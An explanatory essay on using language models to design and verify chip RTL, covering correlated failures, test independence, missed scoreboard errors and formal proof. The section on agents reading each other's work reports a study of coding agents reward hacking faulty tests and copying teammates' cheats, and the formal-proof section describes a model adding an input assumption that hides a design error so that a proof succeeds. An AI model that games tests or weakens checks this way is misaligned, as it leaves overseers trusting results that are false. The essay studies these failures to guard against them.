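For example, take two solutions that each fail three of ten tests. By chance, they would share 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 failures on average. V is 3 × 3 × 7 × 7 / (100 × 9) = 0.49, so the standard deviation is 0.7. If they share two failures, Z is 1.1 / 0.7, or about 1.6. If they share all three, Z is 2.1 / 0.7 = 3.

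The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, with ten tests per problem, and about two-thirds of all pairs were significantly above chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows, the average rose to 3.39. Part of that rise is due to the larger number of edge-case tests, because the maximum Z increases with the number of tests. Two solutions with identical failures score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. That maximum is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for the edge cases, which averaged 20.6 tests per problem. The averages are therefore about 68% and 77% of the maximum.

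Nogueira and colleagues also simulated voting. The average reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test for a problem, was 0.88 for a single solution, 0.90 for a majority vote among three and 0.91 for a majority vote among five. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain the researchers calculated for independent failures, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from the same model, those shares fell to 27% and 24%.

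| Source of the versions | Share of possible gain, three versions | Share of possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Least correlated pair of models | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

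The researchers read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand and found that the overlap in failed tests can understate how much the models' mistakes have in common. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying fault of working from totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

This study tested ordinary software, not RTL, and left out the largest models of its time. Nogueira and colleagues argue that failures should be more correlated in larger projects, because contest problems are short and unambiguous. That is plausible for chip specifications, which leave a lot of timing to the reader. However, the stronger models in the study had failures less like those of other models, so today's best models may do better when paired with each other. The study also counts a shared failure when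 two programs fail the same test with different wrong outputs, so its measured overlap includes errors that a scoreboard would flag.

### Evidence from RTL

The closest evidence for hardware comes from Nvidia. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models ten attempts at each of the 156 problems in VerilogEval. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's testbench. Together the models solved 150 problems, and no single model solved more than 148.

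Liu and colleagues conclude that a mixture of models could eliminate nearly all functional failures. Individual models left between 8 and 111 problems unsolved, but only six problems went unsolved by every model, so most failures are gaps in one model's knowledge that another can fill.

A less hopeful reading is that adding sixteen models to the best one solved only two more problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 8 problems unsolved and Claude Opus 4.6 left 10. If their failures were independent, Nogueira and colleagues' formula would give about 0.5 shared problems (8 × 10 / 156), but the two models share at least six, the number that no model solved. Models from different families also had difficulty with much the same kinds of problem. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at arithmetic circuits but only 71.7% of attempts at sequential logic, the category that includes the four-cycle rule and in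 which outputs depend on earlier clock ticks.

The total of 150 also depends on a trusted testbench to pick the right answer from up to 170 attempts. A project still writing its tests doesn't have one.

However, the six unsolved problems or their testbenches may be faulty. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to complex timing or unusual specifications, but one problem requires only eight flip-flops, which are one-bit stores that update on a clock edge. When all 17 models fail a beginner's exercise, such a fault seems more likely than a gap in knowledge that all the models share. If all six problems are faulty, most of the known overlap between the two best models' failures disappears.

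There is a precedent for this in *VHDLSuite* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for VHDL, the other main hardware language. The researchers used an LLM to convert 206 Verilog problems to VHDL, then tested seven models on them. All seven models failed on the same eight problems. The researchers inspected these by hand and traced the failures to the LLM's rewritten problem descriptions, which had lost information from diagrams and tables or changed what signals meant. Every model worked from the same faulty descriptions, so trying more models would not have helped.

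The best-documented shared misreading involves a delay of one tick, as in the running example. In a design called `pulse_detect`, a signal goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and an output must turn on in the same cycle that the signal returns to 0. The specification even gives an example in which the input 01010 produces the output 00101. Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, had two models write the RTL directly, and in both designs the output turned on too late. One model stored the output in a register and the other tied it to the state after the pulse, but both misread the timing in the same way. If one of them had written the design and the other the reference model, the scoreboard could easily have reported no mismatch.

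Misread specifications cause a large share of the errors in generated RTL. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) attributes most failures, other than those caused by a lack of RTL knowledge, to misinterpreted specifications. In one case, the design reacted to a signal's level instead of its change.

### When the author of the checks can see the design

A model that reads the RTL before it writes the checks can also copy an error it wouldn't have made itself. The "Mirror-RTL" results in *HierSVA* don't show how often this happens, because an assertion that holds on both the correct and the faulty design may miss the bug without copying it.

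In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how faulty RTL affects the number of bugs found. They planted five bugs in each design and gave the model the specification and the faulty RTL. For comparison, they had it write assertions from the correct RTL, which a real project wouldn't have. They report this comparison for 12 designs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The results varied by design. On a small cipher called PRESENT and a Fourier-transform circuit, assertions written from faulty RTL caught more of the planted bugs than those written from correct RTL. Wu and colleagues think the model detected the conflict with the specification and aimed its assertions at it. On two larger designs, the processor openMSP430 and the coprocessor xgate, faulty RTL made the assertions much worse. They explain that bugs are harder to locate in a big design, so the model can end up following the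 wrong implementation. That would be worrying for AI chips, which are far larger than either, but two designs are not enough to establish a trend with size. The comparison also doesn't show what hiding the RTL would do, because the model had either faulty or correct RTL in every condition.

Telling a model to be independent may not help once it has seen the original. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that compares two public catalogues of satellites. To guard against mistakes, the program computed every published count twice, once in Python and once by querying a database. The two routes agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. For example, both found 932 objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not, when the correct number was about 220. Both routes had imported the same list of status codes, and whoever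 wrote the list had misunderstood some of them.

Rovai then showed the faulty Python code to three Claude models and asked each for a second way to compute the count. Some prompts asked for an independent check, some forbade any shared code, and some included the catalogue's definitions of the codes. Of the 75 programs, 72 gave the wrong answer of 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the error, because it stopped and listed the codes that nobody had classified.

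The experiment covered one task, involving satellite catalogues rather than chips, and used models from one company. All 75 programs came from prompts that contained the faulty code, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have been right without it. It does show that a second program can have new names, new structure and comments that cite the documentation, and still contain the first program's mistake. Reviewers of AI-written tests therefore need to ask what the AI was shown when it wrote them, because the tests may look independent even if they aren't.

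### Errors in the test alone

Generated tests contain mistakes too. Shen and colleagues describe a 64-bit counter for which an LLM wrote both the VHDL design and the testbench. The pair needed four versions before it passed, even though the design's logic was correct from the start and never changed.

The first testbench reported four mismatches. It waited for an extra clock edge before checking the output, and the second version removed that wait, which left one mismatch. That mismatch came from a constant in the testbench, an expected value that the model had worked out incorrectly. After 20 clock cycles the top 20 bits of the counter should be on, but the constant had the wrong bits. The third version only reworded some comments. The fourth corrected the constant, and the design passed all 132 checks.

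This error wasted time but did no harm, because the test and the design disagreed. Shen and colleagues point out that their system would have thrown away a correct design if it had run fewer rounds of repair. They argue for judging the correctness of the design and the testbench separately.

A model that can edit the design in response to a failed test could cause a worse outcome. It could have made the counter match the wrong constant, and the two would then have agreed on a mistake that neither the specification nor the first version of the design contained. Some systems do repair designs this way, including MAGE, which writes its own testbench and uses it to debug the design. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) warns of a similar problem in benchmarks, where MAGE and another system by default repair their designs with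 feedback from the same testbench that later grades them. A design can then fit the testbench without meeting the requirements.

### What nobody has measured in these studies

None of these studies measures the formula's second factor when one model writes both the RTL and the tests. Huang and colleagues come fairly close, since they counted how often LLM-written testbenches passed faulty LLM-written designs. But they had no testbenches from a different model for comparison, so their count mixes shared mistakes with ordinary weak tests.

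The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could collect designs that model A got wrong, have models A and B each write tests from the specification, and choose test sets with similar mutation scores. If A's tests passed more of A's faulty designs than B's tests did, the difference would show how many additional faulty designs pass when one model does both jobs. A chip buyer could ask a vendor for this figure, which would be more informative than a coverage percentage.

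### Comparing the remedies

The simplest precaution is to hide the RTL from whoever writes the tests. Kong and colleagues' system does this by generating test plans and inputs from the specification alone. An ordinary script then connects them to the design. On VerilogEval, the script checks the outputs against the benchmark's reference design. A real project would still need someone to write a reference model, also without seeing the RTL. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system solved 98.1% of the VerilogEval problems, 12.8 percentage points more than direct generation. But because hiding the RTL is only one part of the system, this result doesn't isolate its effect.

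Hiding the RTL prevents copying, but two authors can still misread the same sentence, as both models did with `pulse_detect`. It also has a drawback, since Wu and colleagues' results on PRESENT and the Fourier transform suggest that seeing a faulty design sometimes helps a model find the fault. A project could get both benefits by having one author write the first set of tests without seeing the RTL, then freezing those tests. A second author could then read the RTL and add tests, but could not remove or loosen the frozen tests without a person's approval.

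Using a different model for the tests is almost as easy. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, it raised the gain from about a quarter to 44% of what independence would give. The choice of model matters. The least correlated pair did much better than the average, but for one pair of weak models, a vote among five versions lowered reliability. A second model that makes unusual mistakes is still of little use if it makes too many, because engineers will lose time to false alarms.

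Running one model several times is less effective but still useful, at least for assertions. Wu and colleagues ran each model three times on all 83 designs in their benchmark, then merged the assertions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's merged assertions caught 18.5% of planted bugs, up from 9.8% in an average run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's caught 16.3%, up from 11.7%. Merging doesn't need most runs to be right, as voting does, because one good assertion is enough to catch a bug. The merged sets also contained wrong assertions. The researchers could discard those that failed on the correct design, but a project can't do that.

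Hiding the RTL or using a second model doesn't correct a bad specification, so a person also has to review how the models have interpreted it. This is easier if the model states its interpretation before it writes any code. Kong and colleagues' system lists what each signal does under each condition and quotes the sentence that justifies each entry. Automatic checks then look for missing or contradictory entries. With this step, both models got `pulse_detect` right on the first attempt. An engineer could read such a list much faster than the RTL, and would easily notice an entry that allowed an answer on tick 5. Formal methods can help with the separate task of checking the specification's prose for ambiguity.

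People misread specifications too. After finding the error in the satellite counts, Rovai reread the catalogue's documentation and published a corrected figure of 261. A later check against each object's history showed that 42 of those 261 were also wrong, because Rovai had misread the codes for explosions and collisions.

Numerical examples are a useful safeguard because they leave little to interpret. The specification of `pulse_detect` already contained one, and a test that copied it exactly would have failed both models' designs. For the memory, the specification's writers could add that a request on tick 0 must be answered by tick 4, which an engineer could turn directly into a test. A few such tests won't cover a whole chip, but they don't depend on a model's reading of the prose.

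### Agents that read each other's work

Different models can also lose their independence during a project if they see each other's results. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using teams of agents on programming problems, not chip designs. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that simply returned the answer the test expected.

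In teams that shared a file of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Review helped only partly, because although an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file still cheated. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

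Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates don't predict how often agents would cheat on a real project. But chip-design platforms now run several agents on the same design. If those agents influence each other in a similar way, the project will have to hide the design agents' logs and earlier submissions from the test writer, as well as the RTL.

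## Searching a passed regression for missed errors

Test runs can contain visible errors and still pass if the scoreboard never compares the signals that are wrong. Once every test passes, a team has little reason to look at those runs again.

### What a pass leaves out

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Its pulse-width modulation (PWM) controller switches outputs on and off in a regular pattern, for example to dim an LED. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, part of the controller's specification, defines the pattern with three quantities. The period T is the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next. The duty cycle is d/T, where d is how long the output stays on in each period. The phase delay is how late in each period the pulse begins, also as a fraction of T. With a period of 16 clock cycles, a duty cycle of 1/4 and a phase delay of 1/2, the output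 turns on at cycle 8 and off at cycle 12.

*Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the block's scoreboard checks much less than this. It never measures the phase delay, so a pulse that runs from cycle 9 to cycle 13 passes. It silently discards any pulse whose period differs from the expected one. If an error stretches the period from 16 cycles to 17, the scoreboard discards the faulty pulses, has nothing left to compare and reports a pass.

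Discarding some pulses is reasonable. Open Se Cura's *PWM DV document*, a copy of the block's verification plan, explains that the scoreboard drops the first two readings from each channel because they may not match the channel's settings. But a rule that drops every pulse with the wrong period also drops the evidence of an error.

People had meant to check the phase. In the same plan, the monitor records a delay for calculating it, and an older test plan, OpenTitan's *Stage V1 Testpoints*, includes a check that the phase matches its setting. Nothing in the published results showed that the check was missing. In OpenTitan's regression report for a release candidate of August 2024, the line for "phase" shows 50 passes out of 50. The lines for duty cycle, polarity and six other features show the same figure because they all refer to the same 50 runs of one random test. Functional coverage was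 99.01%, but for phase the coverage plan measured only whether the tests had tried various delays, not whether the pulses came at the right time.

OpenTitan has since added a separate phase test, listed in its *pwm testplan*. The test passed all 25 runs in a May 2026 report from lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the project. But a new test changes the inputs. Unless the scoreboard now compares the phase as well, those 25 passes are no better evidence that the phase is correct than the earlier 50.

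### Reading the traces of passed tests

Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues built a system that searches passed regressions for scoreboard escapes like these. It uses one model, Claude Opus 5.5, in three separate roles, with ordinary software in between.

The system first chooses tests that cover something no other test covers, or that reach parts of the design where coverage has gaps. It runs them again and records every signal in the block, including internal ones that the scoreboard can't access. This recording, the trace, is far too long for a language model to read directly. The PWM controller's most basic test lasts 51,000 clock cycles and involves 389 signals, or nearly 20 million values. A program therefore condenses the trace into patterns, such as a signal that stays constant or counts up by one, and checks that the condensed version expands to exactly the original values.

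In its first role, the model reads the condensed trace and the specification, but not the RTL, and lists any behaviour that may contradict the specification. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ask it which behaviours don't match the specification, rather than whether the observed behaviour is legal, because they think the second question would encourage the model to find a reading of the specification that excuses the behaviour.

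In its second role, the model turns the reported anomalies into assertions. For the late pulse, it might write that the output must turn on when the controller's counter reaches the phase setting. It needs the design's signal names and some of its conditions, so it receives an excerpt of the RTL around the suspicious signals, with the comments removed. It is instructed to take the required behaviour from the specification alone, but the satellite experiment showed that such an instruction may not be enough.

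JasperGold, Cadence's formal tool, then tries to prove each assertion on the design. If it finds a counterexample, the model, in its third role, writes a test to reproduce it in the project's own testbench. When this works, the engineer gets a test in which the assertion fails while the scoreboard still reports a pass. The whole process took a median of 9.6 minutes per design, most of it spent on simulation.

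### Making errors that the tests miss

To measure how well the system works, the researchers needed errors that a real regression overlooks. Bug trackers list only the errors that someone found, so the researchers generated their own with the tool from *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a language model for mutation testing instead of a fixed set of edits.

BugGen divides a module into regions by function, and one agent picks a region that has had few errors so far. Another agent picks a type of error from a list of eight, such as a missing assignment, a loop that starts one step late or a state machine that moves to the wrong state. A third agent edits the code. In one example it changed "and" to "or" in a condition, which let a block move on when only one of two signals was on. The tool then compiles the altered design and runs the regression. It normally keeps an error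 only if at least one test fails, because its main purpose is to produce examples for training debugging tools.

The errors that BugGen rejects can be more revealing. Of 1,000 changes to five OpenTitan blocks, 538 made a test fail, 358 didn't compile, and 104 compiled but passed every test. Of those 104, 72 were in the control logic for AES encryption. Jasper and colleagues treat all 104 as gaps in the tests, but that is probably an overcount. BugGen only compiles and simulates the altered designs, so it can't distinguish a missed error from a change that doesn't affect the design's behavior.

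Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues inserted 564 single-line errors into four other OpenTitan blocks. They reversed BugGen's rule by keeping the 241 errors that passed every test, then applied three filters to remove those that couldn't serve as a fair test.

- The duplicate filter merged identical changes, and changes that amount to the same thing, such as two kinds of "not" operator that behave alike on a single bit.
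- The equivalence filter had JasperGold compare the altered design with the original for all legal inputs. If their outputs always match, the change isn't an error. The researchers kept a change only if the tool found a difference, and dropped it if the tool couldn't decide.
- The activation filter ran both designs through the regression and compared their outputs. If these matched on every cycle, the tests had never brought out the error, so no trace could show it.

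The researchers also excluded some designs for practical reasons, including traces too long for the model. That left 68 candidates.

The activation filter was necessary for this study, but the errors it removed would still be in a manufactured chip. Finding them requires new tests, because old traces can show only errors that the existing tests triggered and the scoreboard missed.

### What the system found

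A candidate changes the design's behaviour, but it is a scoreboard escape only if the new behaviour violates the specification. To confirm an escape, the researchers required a "qualified" assertion, one that fails on the altered design and that JasperGold proves non-vacuously on the original.

| Block | Errors inserted | Passed every test | Candidates | Confirmed | Reproduced by a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
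| PWM controller | 62 | 46 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| Pattern generator | 124 | 84 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Serial bus controller | 60 | 50 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Random number generator | 318 | 61 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 564 | 241 | 68 | 41 | 36 |

The system confirmed 41 of the 68 candidates, or 60%. The true detection rate may be higher, because some of the other 27 may not violate any stated requirement. The trace reader described the inserted error in 55 designs, but in 14 of these the model then failed to write a qualifying assertion. An engineer could still have used those 14 reports.

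For comparison, the researchers had the model write assertions from the specification and a list of the design's signals, without any trace. These caught 11 of the 68. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model wrote these assertions only once for each of the four blocks, while the full system ran separately on all 68 altered designs. More attempts would probably have caught more errors, as they did when Wu and colleagues merged three runs. But without the trace, the model has no information about what went wrong in a particular design, and the trace reader found what went wrong in most designs on its first attempt.

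The regression was also lighter than OpenTitan's own. It ran each test once, with one set of random inputs, whereas OpenTitan ran its main PWM test 50 times. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues accept that more runs might have caught some of the 68. More runs would never catch a wrong phase delay, though, because the scoreboard ignores it.

### Sorting the alarms without a correct design

JasperGold checked 167 of the model's assertions. Of these, 71 qualified and 86 were false positives, meaning they failed on the original design. The other 10 were vacuous, undecided or true of both versions.

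The researchers could separate the 71 from the 86 only because they had the original design, which they treated as error-free. Real projects have no such design, because one known to be error-free would not need verification. An engineer would have to review each failed assertion, along with the model's report and the counterexample, and decide whether the design or the assertion is wrong.

The reproducing test doesn't settle this decision on its own. It shows that the behaviour can occur and that the scoreboard accepts it, but not that the specification forbids it. Simulation can also make a wrong assertion look right. Several false positives failed on the altered design but not on the original in the same test, so only the formal proof exposed them.

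If all 86 false positives also failed on the altered designs, an engineer would have received 157 alarms, 45% of them correct. The share would probably be lower in real use. Every design in this experiment contained an inserted error, but Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues intend the system for the end of a project, when few errors remain. False alarms then make up more of the total, even if the model is just as good.

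Many of the false alarms, however, reflected real contradictions between OpenTitan's documentation and its RTL. When given the four original designs, the trace reader reported nine anomalies, and all nine were contradictions of this kind. For example, the PWM documentation describes an output register that delays each pulse by one clock cycle, but the RTL has no such delay. The scoreboard couldn't have detected this, because shifting every pulse by one cycle changes neither its length nor its period.

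All 31 of the pattern generator's false positives come from a contradiction between its documentation and its RTL. According to the documentation, disabling a channel resets it and returns its outputs to their inactive level, but in the RTL, a channel that software disables halfway through a pattern stays active. The 31 assertions count as false only because the study assumed that the RTL was right. If the documentation states what the designers intended, the assertions found a real error in a released design. If it's out of date, programmers who rely on it will write software that doesn't work as they expect.

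The alarms from the serial bus controller were less useful, as most of its 19 false positives demanded tighter timing than the RTL provides.

Counting assertions exaggerates the work, because one decision about the disabled channel would settle 31 alarms. Someone who knows what the block is for still has to make that decision, and a team close to tapeout has a strong incentive to blame the assertion. A buyer who wants to rely on this kind of search could ask for the list of dismissed alarms, with the sentence in the specification that justifies each dismissal. The list would be much shorter if the vendor had corrected its documentation first.

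### Behaviour that is missing

Correcting the documentation, which the researchers deliberately left as they found it, might help the trace reader too. In the 13 designs where it missed the inserted error, its report focused on a contradiction that existed before the error was inserted. In one PWM design, a counter no longer went back to zero when software changed the settings. The model mentioned this only in passing, while reporting an anomaly that was mainly about a problem also present in the original, so the researchers counted the error as missed. They also attribute some misses to traces that were too long for the model to read at once.

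Several of the 13 errors removed a behaviour instead of changing it. For example, one altered random number generator never raises its fatal alert, the signal that reports a serious fault. The model can compare a wrong value in the trace with the specification, but a missing alert is a signal that stays off, as a working alert does when there is no fault. To notice the error, the model has to work out from the specification what should trigger the alert, find that event in the trace, and then see that no alert follows.

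OpenTitan's own conventional tests also missed the error that the AI check missed, because the random number generator's scoreboard doesn't compare the alert outputs and its error test turns off the check for the fatal alert. The error is in a part of the design that matters only when something else has already gone wrong.

Older research on ordinary text found the same weakness. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The best average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on changes to software code. When the researchers instead added lines that didn't belong to the code changes, all three models they tried scored at least 86%. They suspect that the attention mechanism, which links each piece of text to other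 pieces, has nothing to link to where a line is absent.

Those models are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of how Claude Opus 5.5 would do. Reading a trace is also harder in one respect, because a specification isn't a line-by-line copy of what the trace should contain. But in *AbsenceBench*, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a placeholder wherever they had removed something. Neither study tried it, but a similar remedy for a chip might be to give the model a list of every event the specification requires and have it find each one in the trace.

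### A duplicate transfer in a bus bridge

A model can also write a scoreboard that catches errors that conventional ones miss. *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (Kumar, 2026) describes a case from Arm, the chip design company. The design was a bridge between two buses, the shared connections that carry data between parts of a chip. It passes requests from a fast bus to a simpler one that serves peripherals such as timers.

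The bridge had an error that nobody had planted. If two requests arrived back to back while the peripheral was still signaling that it needed more time, the bridge cleared an internal flag too early and repeated a transfer it had already completed. The duplicate transfer corrupted the peripheral's internal state, and the sender received no indication of a problem.

Kumar tested the bridge with three testbenches. An expert wrote one by hand, a standard template tool produced another, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the third. Only GPT-4-turbo's found the error. Its scoreboard counted transfers separately on the two buses and raised an alarm when one request led to two completions. The template tool's testbench checked each bus but didn't compare the counts. The expert's testbench reached 92.7% functional coverage, but its coverage plan didn't include this combination of conditions.

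The model had help finding the error, because its input, a structured description of the bridge, listed back-to-back requests with a waiting peripheral as a situation to test. That hint wasn't enough by itself, though, because by Kumar's account the versions of the system with low quality scores missed the error, including one that had the same description but no feedback from the compiler or the coverage results. People also corrected 97 of the testbench's 4,623 lines.

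This is one error in one design, and a different expert might have caught it, so it doesn't show how often model-written scoreboards beat conventional ones. But GPT-4-turbo was already an old model in 2026, and the check that worked was simple. Comparing the number of requests with the number of answers would also catch the memory that loses the second of two back-to-back requests, whether a person or a model wrote the comparison.

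## What formal proof settles and what it leaves open

Formal proofs cover cases that tests miss, and a program can check every step. If the checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it.

### Why a proof doesn't depend on its author

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI systems to prove properties of cryptographic software. They conclude that AI output can't compromise the soundness of the results, because the kernel checks every proof.

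This argument is correct, but it covers only the steps of the proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reduces the review of a proof to two questions: whether it passed the checker and whether the theorem is the intended one. The checker's kernel settles only the first. For a chip, someone still has to judge whether the assertions match the specification, whether there are enough of them, whether the assumptions about inputs are realistic, and whether the tool and its model of the hardware are correct.

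### How a tool proves an assertion

Most formal verification of chips uses model checking, in which the tool looks for the proof itself. The basic method is induction. Let I describe the states in which the chip can start, T what can happen in one tick, P the assertion, and P′ the same assertion one tick later. The tool has to show that

I ⇒ P

P ∧ T ⇒ P′

In words, the assertion holds at the start, and no tick leads from a state that satisfies it to one that violates it.

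*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a true assertion that induction can't prove on its own. A circuit adds three numbers, a, b and c, in two ways. On the first tick it stores a + b and c in registers r1 and r2, and a + c and b in r3 and r4. On the next tick it adds each pair, and the assertion is that the two totals match. They always do, but the induction step also considers states that can't occur, such as one where the current totals match but the stored pairs have different sums. One tick later the totals differ, so the proof fails. Adding the helper assertion r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 rules out those states, and the proof succeeds.

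A conventional engine that works bit by bit has trouble finding this helper, because the number of clauses needed to express it grows at least as fast as 2ᵂ for W-bit numbers. A language model can read the code and guess the equation. A wrong guess does little harm, because the tool must prove the helper too. In *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026), the assertion to prove is x < y. If the model suggests the false helper y − x = 3, the tool finds a state that violates it, discards the helper and continues with the original assertion.

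When the tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in time, the result is undetermined. The tool may still have done bounded model checking, which examines every input sequence up to a fixed number of ticks after reset. This is good at finding errors, but it proves nothing about later ticks.

Equivalence checking, which compares two versions of a design, is also stricter than testing. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* cites an earlier finding that, of the LLM-generated designs that passed every testbench in a common benchmark, 44.2% failed formal verification. But equivalence checking doesn't catch errors in the version used as the reference. For example, if the RTL wrongly answers on the fifth tick, a netlist that does the same will still pass.

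### Choosing what to prove

In *Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models*, Müller, Jha and colleagues had models write assertions for two OpenTitan blocks, working from the blocks' documentation. GPT-5 mini wrote 230 assertions for the pattern generator, of which 23.9% had valid syntax. JasperGold proved 94.7% of the valid ones, but they covered only 38.4% of the design. For the timer, it proved only 49.7% of the valid assertions, yet coverage was 67.6%. GPT-5 mini is an old model, but the comparison is another reason not to rely on proof rates. Models also have difficulty turning an error they have already noticed into an assertion, which Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues call the weakest link in their system.

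### Assumptions about the inputs

A formal tool checks every possible input, including some that the rest of the chip never sends. Engineers exclude these with assumptions. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove one block correct under assumptions about its neighbours, then prove that the neighbours meet them. For example, a rule about the requests a processor core sends to memory is an assumption in the memory's proof and an assertion in the core's proof. This lets a team verify a large chip block by block. The proofs of two blocks can also depend on each other, provided that each assumes the other block meets its rules only on earlier clock ticks, because then neither block can be the first to violate its rules.

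An assumption that is too strong hides errors. Suppose the memory sometimes pauses to refresh its contents, and a request that arrives during a refresh gets its answer on the sixth tick. The tool finds this counterexample to the four-cycle rule. An engineer, or a model with instructions to make the proof succeed, then adds an assumption:

```
assume:  refreshing |-> !req
assert:  req |-> ##[1:4] ack
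```

The first line makes the tool assume that no request arrives during a refresh. The tool now proves the four-cycle rule, and the proof isn't vacuous, because requests arrive at other times. But the design hasn't changed, and it still responds late if the core sends a request during a refresh.

The assumption could be legitimate. If the core's specification requires it to wait for refreshes to finish, the core's team can prove that it does. But if `refreshing` is a signal inside the memory that the core can't read, the core has no way to meet that requirement.

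*FCP* (2026) states that an assumption is legitimate only if it restricts the block's environment. Its system compares several formal readings of a specification. An earlier version pooled the readings' assumptions, and one that masked a problem caused that version's only false assurances. The current version checks each property under the assumptions of its own reading.

Something similar happens in software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a real bug in an Android driver, where a negative number supplied by the user could cause an overflow. If a model writing the setup code for an automatic analysis restricts that number to safe values, the analysis misses the bug. Human reviewers had also overlooked it.

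Su and colleagues forbid the model to add assumptions or edit the design, and they count any run that does so as a failure. Simulation offers another safeguard, because a simulator can check an assumption as if it were an assertion. If a proof assumed that the core never sends a request during a refresh, for example, the regression would fail if the core ever sent one. A buyer could ask for a list of every assumption, with the proof or test that supports it.

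### The tool and its model of the hardware

A proof assistant's kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, but a model checker is a large program that may have its own bugs. *FCP* therefore runs two engines independently. If one reports a proof and the other a counterexample, the system records a disagreement instead of a proof. Alternatively, the engine can produce a certificate that a separate program can check. Zheng and colleagues describe IC3-Evolve, which relies on such certificates when a language model rewrites parts of the model checker. None of this rules out deliberate tampering with the tools.

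The formal description of the hardware can also be wrong. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used Claude Code to write proofs about xv6, a small operating system, running on a model of a RISC-V computer. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions a processor executes. The researchers didn't need to read the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checked them. They found one bug in the RISC-V model that the work relied on, 11 in xv6, and one in the software that translates the model into Lean, another proof assistant.

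### Designs proved against a model-written contract

The stepwise refinement study, published in June 2026 and later revised, uses proof while building the design. A model first translates the specification into a contract, a formal statement of what the design must do, written in Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. The system then turns the contract into a design in small steps. At each step, the model proposes one decision, such as a register's next value. The system makes the change only after Dafny proves that the step's conditions hold, and it backtracks if no proposal works. An ordinary program translates the result into RTL.

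For example, one circuit finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers held in registers. Its contract requires the GCD of the two registers' values to stay the same throughout. The model's proposed step subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4. Dafny proves that each subtraction preserves the GCD.

A circuit that did nothing would also satisfy this contract. To keep the example short, the researchers left out the requirement that the two numbers eventually become equal. They proved that requirement separately, by showing that the sum of the numbers shrinks until they match. In a larger contract, a reviewer could easily overlook such a gap. The system checks for contradictions and for outputs that no clause constrains, and a model translates the contract back into prose and compares it with the specification. That model could misread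 the specification in the same way as the first, and the researchers still rely on engineers to confirm that the contract is right.

They tested the system on 236 problems from three benchmarks and found that 26 were defective. The table shows how many designs passed the benchmark's testbench when all the methods used Gemini 4 Argon. MAGE and ACE-RTL are agent systems that repair their designs after failed tests.

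| Method | Sound problems (210) | Contradictory (9) | Faulty testbench (9) | Ambiguous (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one attempt | 200 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| MAGE, testbench hidden | 202 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Stepwise refinement | 201 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| MAGE, testbench visible | 210 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| ACE-RTL, testbench visible | 210 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Stepwise refinement, expected behaviour added to the prompt | 204 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

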